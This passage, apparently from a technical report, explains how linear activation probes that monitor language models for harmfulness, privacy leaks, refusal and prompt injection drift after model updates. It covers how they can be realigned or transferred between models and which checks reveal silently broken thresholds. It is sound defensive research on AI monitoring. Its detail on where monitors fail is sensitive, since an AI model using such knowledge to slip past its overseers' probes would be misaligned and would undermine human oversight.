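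Another easy repair is to recompute, on new prompts, the means and standard deviations used to standardise each coordinate. This corrects a shift or a separate scaling of each coordinate, but the new prompts need the same mix of classes as the training data. If half the training prompts were harmful and only 1% of current traffic is, the new mean is close to the benign class's mean. Subtracting it instead of the old mean raises every score by about half the gap between the classes, which puts typical benign prompts at the decision boundary, which used to lie midway between the classes.

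### Realignment without labels

Where the drift has damaged the ranking, a new threshold cannot help. Realignment instead tries to undo the movement of the representations:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model, and record the representations h and h′ at the probe's layer.
2. Fit a matrix A that makes Ah′ as close as possible to h, usually after subtracting each model's mean.
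3. Apply the old probe to Ah′. As with a filter, this amounts to giving the probe new weights, Aᵀw, so it adds no cost in use.
4. Test the result on prompts that were not used to fit A.

The prompts need no labels because the map is trained to turn each new representation into the old one for the same prompt. The same map works for every probe on that layer. The operator does need the old model, or representations saved from it before it was retired.

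Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample. In 105 of them, the fixed probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111:

| Property | Combinations needing repair, of 54 | AUC before the update | AUC after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
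| High stakes | 24 | – | – |
| Refusal | 9 | – | – |

Two controls show that the pairing of old and new representations mattered. Duan replaced the map with a random rotation in one, and fitted a map to shuffled pairs in the other. In both cases, the probes performed much worse than with no repair.

Duan's criterion for success was lenient. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. The AUCs for privacy and harmfulness are well above 0.70, but each is the best label-free result for that concept.

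Duan also reports that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but a criterion based on AUC could not have detected such a need.

Shire and Kim tested the old threshold after realignment and found that it was often wrong. They fitted maps for three groups of nine cases, two consisting of released updates and one of their own fine-tuned models. With ridge regression, which chooses A by least squares with a penalty on large entries, the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which only allows rotations and reflections, it missed by that much in 13. One likely reason is that regression predictions vary less than the values they predict, which moves the highest benign scores closer to the average. Operators should therefore reset the threshold after realigning.

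Realignment can also fail to restore the ranking. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study that followed probes through the training stages of two models. In that study, realignment closed much of the gap between the fixed probe and a refitted one, but it sometimes fell short of the refitted probe or did worse than the fixed one. Realignment succeeded every time in Duan's tests, but they covered only three fine-tuning updates on two small models.

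### When refitting is the simpler choice

Refitting a probe after a model update often requires no new labels. A label that depends only on the prompt remains correct after the update, so an operator who kept the training prompts can run them through the new model and fit the probe again. Realignment is most useful when those prompts are gone or their owner cannot share them. Refitting does not help if the update has made the property harder to read linearly, as the reinforcement-learning run on OLMo appears to have done.

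With only a few labels, fitting thousands of weights from scratch is risky. One compromise is to fit new weights but penalise their distance from the old weights instead of their length. Alpman and Altun tried this when transferring probes to a new model, and it met their standard for improvement on only one of four tasks.

### Carrying a probe to a different model

Realignment is hardest when the new model has a different architecture, number of coordinates and training history. Alpman and Altun moved probes between six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models in a pair and fitted a Procrustes map between the layers at 60% of each model's depth.

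They compared difference-of-means probes (which they call mean-shift probes) with logistic regression and covariance-corrected probes. The table gives AUC on the new model for 12 pairs of models. The last column gives the AUC of a difference-of-means probe trained directly on the new model with labels.

| Task | Strong covariance correction | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Trained on the new model |
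|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 0.940 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| XSTest | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| MATH-500 | 0.608 | 0.705 | 0.776 | 0.787 |

The difference of means transferred best or tied for best on every task, and the result held on 18 further pairs. Part of this advantage was already present on the model the probes were trained on, where strong covariance correction also gave worse probes, probably because it depends on low-variance directions that are hard to estimate. When Alpman and Altun fitted moderately corrected directions to separate halves of the training data, the cosine between them was below 0.2, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the difference of means.

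The rest is specific to transfer. High-variance directions in the representations matched better between models than low-variance ones. On TruthfulQA, a weaker penalty raised AUC on the original model from 0.87 to 0.93 but lowered it on the new model from 0.82 to 0.81. Choosing the penalty by validation on the original model can therefore make it too weak for the new one.

The difference of means does not always outperform logistic regression. When Alpman and Altun trained probes on one prompt-injection dataset and tested them on another, the logistic probe had an AUC of 0.84 and the difference of means 0.78. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with 600 texts drawn from prose, code, dialogue and other languages raised these to 0.94 and 0.89.

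Procrustes transferred probes better than ridge regression, neural networks and other flexible maps, even though it reproduced the source model's representations of ordinary text less accurately. With 600 sentences, the median AUC of the transferred probes was 0.88 for Procrustes and 0.81 to 0.85 for the flexible maps, while the average cosine was 0.60 for Procrustes and 0.66 to 0.71 for the flexible maps. Procrustes still transferred probes better with 20,000 sentences, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

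The explanation is that a least-squares map minimizes average error, to which low-variance directions contribute little. Along a direction with variance v, a ridge penalty of λ multiplies the map by about v/(v + λ). With λ = 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its size, while one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%. A probe may rely on the directions that shrink most. On the SQuAD sentences, a quarter of the directions held 97% of the variance, yet 40% of the squared length of the MATH-500 probe's weights lay outside them. A rotation avoids this problem because it cannot shrink any direction relative to the others.

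It takes few labelled examples from the new model to train a probe that beats a transferred one. The transferred difference-of-means probe was about as good as the best probe trained on at most 4 such examples for XSTest, 19 for hh-rlhf, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for MATH-500. Labels are essential if the probe predicts the model's own behaviour. For a probe that predicts whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, AUC fell from 0.78 on the original model to 0.71 after transfer. Much of the loss occurred because the two models changed their answers on different prompts, which no map between representations can correct.

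### What to check after an update

A sensible first check uses only stored benign prompts. Counting how many exceed the old threshold gives the false-alarm rate directly, but at a 1% target the count depends on about ten prompts in a thousand. Shire and Kim propose a steadier estimate based on the mean μ and standard deviation τ of all the benign scores, before (0) and after (1) the update. For a threshold T, the rate changes by an estimated factor of

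Φ(−(T − μ₁)/τ₁) / Φ(−(T − μ₀)/τ₀)

If the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the factor is 3.4. They raise an alarm if the factor is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 92% of the cases in which the probe's false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and 10% of the other cases. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of the first group. A general statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores flagged more of the first group than this check did, but it also flagged almost half of the other cases.

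To measure how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, the operator needs labelled examples of both classes, not just benign prompts. The operator should compare class separation and recall at the current threshold with their earlier values. If separation has not fallen, a new threshold is enough. If it has, the operator can refit or realign, then reset the threshold and test again on labelled prompts not used in the repair.

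Average confidence is a poor substitute for these checks because it depends on how far scores lie from the boundary, not on which side they fall. In the first section's example, lowering every score by 2 cut accuracy from 84% to 58%. If that probe was well calibrated before the shift, its average confidence rises from 84% to 91%. The shift moves the negative examples further from the boundary and puts the positive examples on the wrong side, as far from it as before.
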